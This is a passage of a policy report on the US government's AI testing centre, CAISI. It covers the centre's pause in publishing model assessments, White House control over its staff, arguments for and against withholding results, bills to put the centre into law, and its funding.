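| July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Model assessment |
| July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, with the UK's AI Security Institute | Model assessment |
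| October | Key practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | Draft guidance |

Other organisations published two of the centre's joint projects. The international testing network, to which the centre belongs, issued its guide to evaluations in July, and Scale AI published the DualChem benchmark in October.

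The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. The centre seems to have stopped assessing particular models, and it stopped after July rather than in June. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the Journal's report. Two assessments appeared while agencies were still working on the order, and none has appeared since the White House finished its testing framework in August.

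Both July assessments were of Chinese models that anybody can download, so the order may have covered only American models or only the most dangerous results. Officials may instead have approved the two assessments as exceptions. The centre may also have had nothing ready to publish. CAISI published no assessments between December 2025 and May 2026 either, so a four-month gap proves little by itself. But members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and the administration has not publicly answered.

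The lack of reports on American models began before the June order. In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. CAISI has published nothing similar. Buyers therefore cannot infer from the absence of a critical report on an American model that the government found no problems with it.

### Who the centre's staff answer to

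On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said that trouble coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

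In November, two former officials described a similar but looser arrangement to the Associated Press. They said people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and they spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

One report relies on a serving White House official and the other on former officials, but both describe a change in the same direction. The White House therefore probably now has a direct say in the centre's work, although Raman is still officially in charge. It is unclear how formal the White House's role is, or whether it covers the release of results.

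The arrangement is harder to judge because it is informal. If a report is withheld, Commerce and the White House can each blame the other, whereas an open transfer by executive order would show who was responsible.

### The administration's case

The strongest argument for political control is that deciding whether to study Chinese models or bias in hiring means setting public priorities, in which voters should have a say. They elected a president who had promised a different AI policy, and they cannot vote out a laboratory's staff. The complaints of 2023 and 2024 suggest that when elected officials do not set these priorities, private funders and a circle of like-minded experts may set them instead.

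The security argument for withholding results has become stronger as the models have improved. Criminals may learn from a detailed report on how well a new model breaks into networks which model to use and which methods work. It is also reasonable to hold back results while the NSA decides on a secret threshold, since a series of published scores might reveal it.

Officials also argue that ideology had damaged NIST's neutrality. Many Americans disagree about diversity programmes and who should decide what counts as misinformation. On this view, a measurement laboratory that takes sides on such questions will lose the trust of half the country, and removing these topics from its work restores its credibility.

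Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the President might also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. An office whose findings reach decision-makers may do more good than an independent one they ignore.

### The critics' case

Critics reply that the government is now both promoting American AI and deciding what the public may learn about its faults. Officials who want American companies to win have a motive to release a poor result for a Chinese model and withhold one for an American model. If the centre tests ten models and releases only the three results that suit its political superiors, it can give a misleading overall picture without falsifying any numbers.

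This would also make favourable results less useful to the companies that earn them, because customers will not believe a pass if they think that failures stay secret. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the gutting of agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

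The public has few other sources of such information. The signatories of the White House accord largely police themselves, and the administration has not said how it will check on them. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where the government crashes cars, publishes the data and sets mandatory standards. Some AI test results could help attackers, whereas a crash test does not teach anyone to cause crashes. But CAISI's results on reliability, cost or resistance to hijacked emails help buyers far more than attackers.

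Losing staff may do the most lasting damage. The centre is small and has lost two directors and other staff. Experts who can test advanced models can earn much more at the companies they would be testing, and few will choose a government laboratory where they may not be able to publish and could lose their post within days because of where they used to work.

In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role but asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that CAISI's work had helped American developers and warned users about flaws in Chinese models.

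That seems the right compromise, provided that somebody defines "possible" in writing. Security concerns justify withholding attack methods and perhaps some scores, but not the fact that a test took place or the general kinds of risk it covered. A disclosure rule fixed before testing, and applied equally to American and foreign models, would meet most of the critics' objections without helping attackers.

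### Bills to put the centre into law

The Commerce Department created the centre and can rename, move or close it. Several bills would change this.

| Bill | Main terms | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | A centre inside NIST for five years; $20 million a year | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026; still listed as in committee in late August |
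| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Puts the centre into law and has it license private auditors of large AI developers; $300 million over three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | NIST must establish the centre if funds are available | Introduced in April 2026 |

The first bill has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee adopted a substitute text that made technical changes and added work on agents, on explaining AI outputs and on AI systems that do AI research. PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* is the source for the bill's status in August. There was no sign of a vote by the full House by early December.

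The 16 June version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would protect the centre's existence better than its findings. The centre would have to assess both American systems and those of foreign adversaries, so an administration could not lawfully ignore either. Its director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

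However, the director "may" release an assessment but would not have to. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no protection from dismissal. An administration that did not want assessments published could therefore choose a director who preferred not to publish them.

The bill would also give developers some control, because the centre could not publish information a company had supplied without that company's consent. It is unclear whether this would cover the centre's own test results on a model that a company had lent it. If it did, the bill would write the present imbalance into law, since American developers could block bad reports but the makers of freely downloadable Chinese models could not. Congress could avoid this by stating that the results belong to the government and requiring a public summary of every assessment within a fixed time.

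The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk reports, and auditors approved by the centre would check their compliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This would give the centre real power and more money, but would also attract more pressure from industry and politicians. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the draft would also override many state AI laws, which makes it harder to pass. The third bill, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, leaves the centre dependent on annual funding.

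The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a separate proposal, that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the NSA's assessments. The NSA both helps to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and applies it, and the paper argues that no outsider with the right expertise can catch its errors. The research centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. The plan would add time and cost. Because the assessors would still depend on government contracts, it protects better against mistakes and company influence than against political pressure.

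CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* described the state of AI legislation in September. Wheatley's (2026) *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* reported that members of both parties formed a caucus in November to work on AI safety laws.

### The budget

For fiscal year 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. Because the $10 million is a maximum, Commerce could give the centre less and still follow Congress's direction. The full $10 million would be about an eighth of what the UK's equivalent receives.

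Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure. The bill would only authorise the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

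OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may sincerely want a competent government tester, but it is awkward for the centre to owe its budget to lobbying by a firm it tests. The centre already depends on developers for early access to their models, and they can withdraw that access. Steady public funding would not end that dependence, but it would let the centre buy ordinary access and test released models without anyone's permission.

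As of early December, NIST's funding for 2027 is unsettled. *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (Hill Heat, 2026) reports that the House proposal would give NIST around $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026. The $1 billion seems to refer to NIST's main research account, since its total for 2026 was $1.85 billion. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators published their own draft on 12 November and that Congress has until 11 December to agree on funding or extend current levels. Setting a minimum for the centre in that funding law would protect it sooner than any of the bills would.
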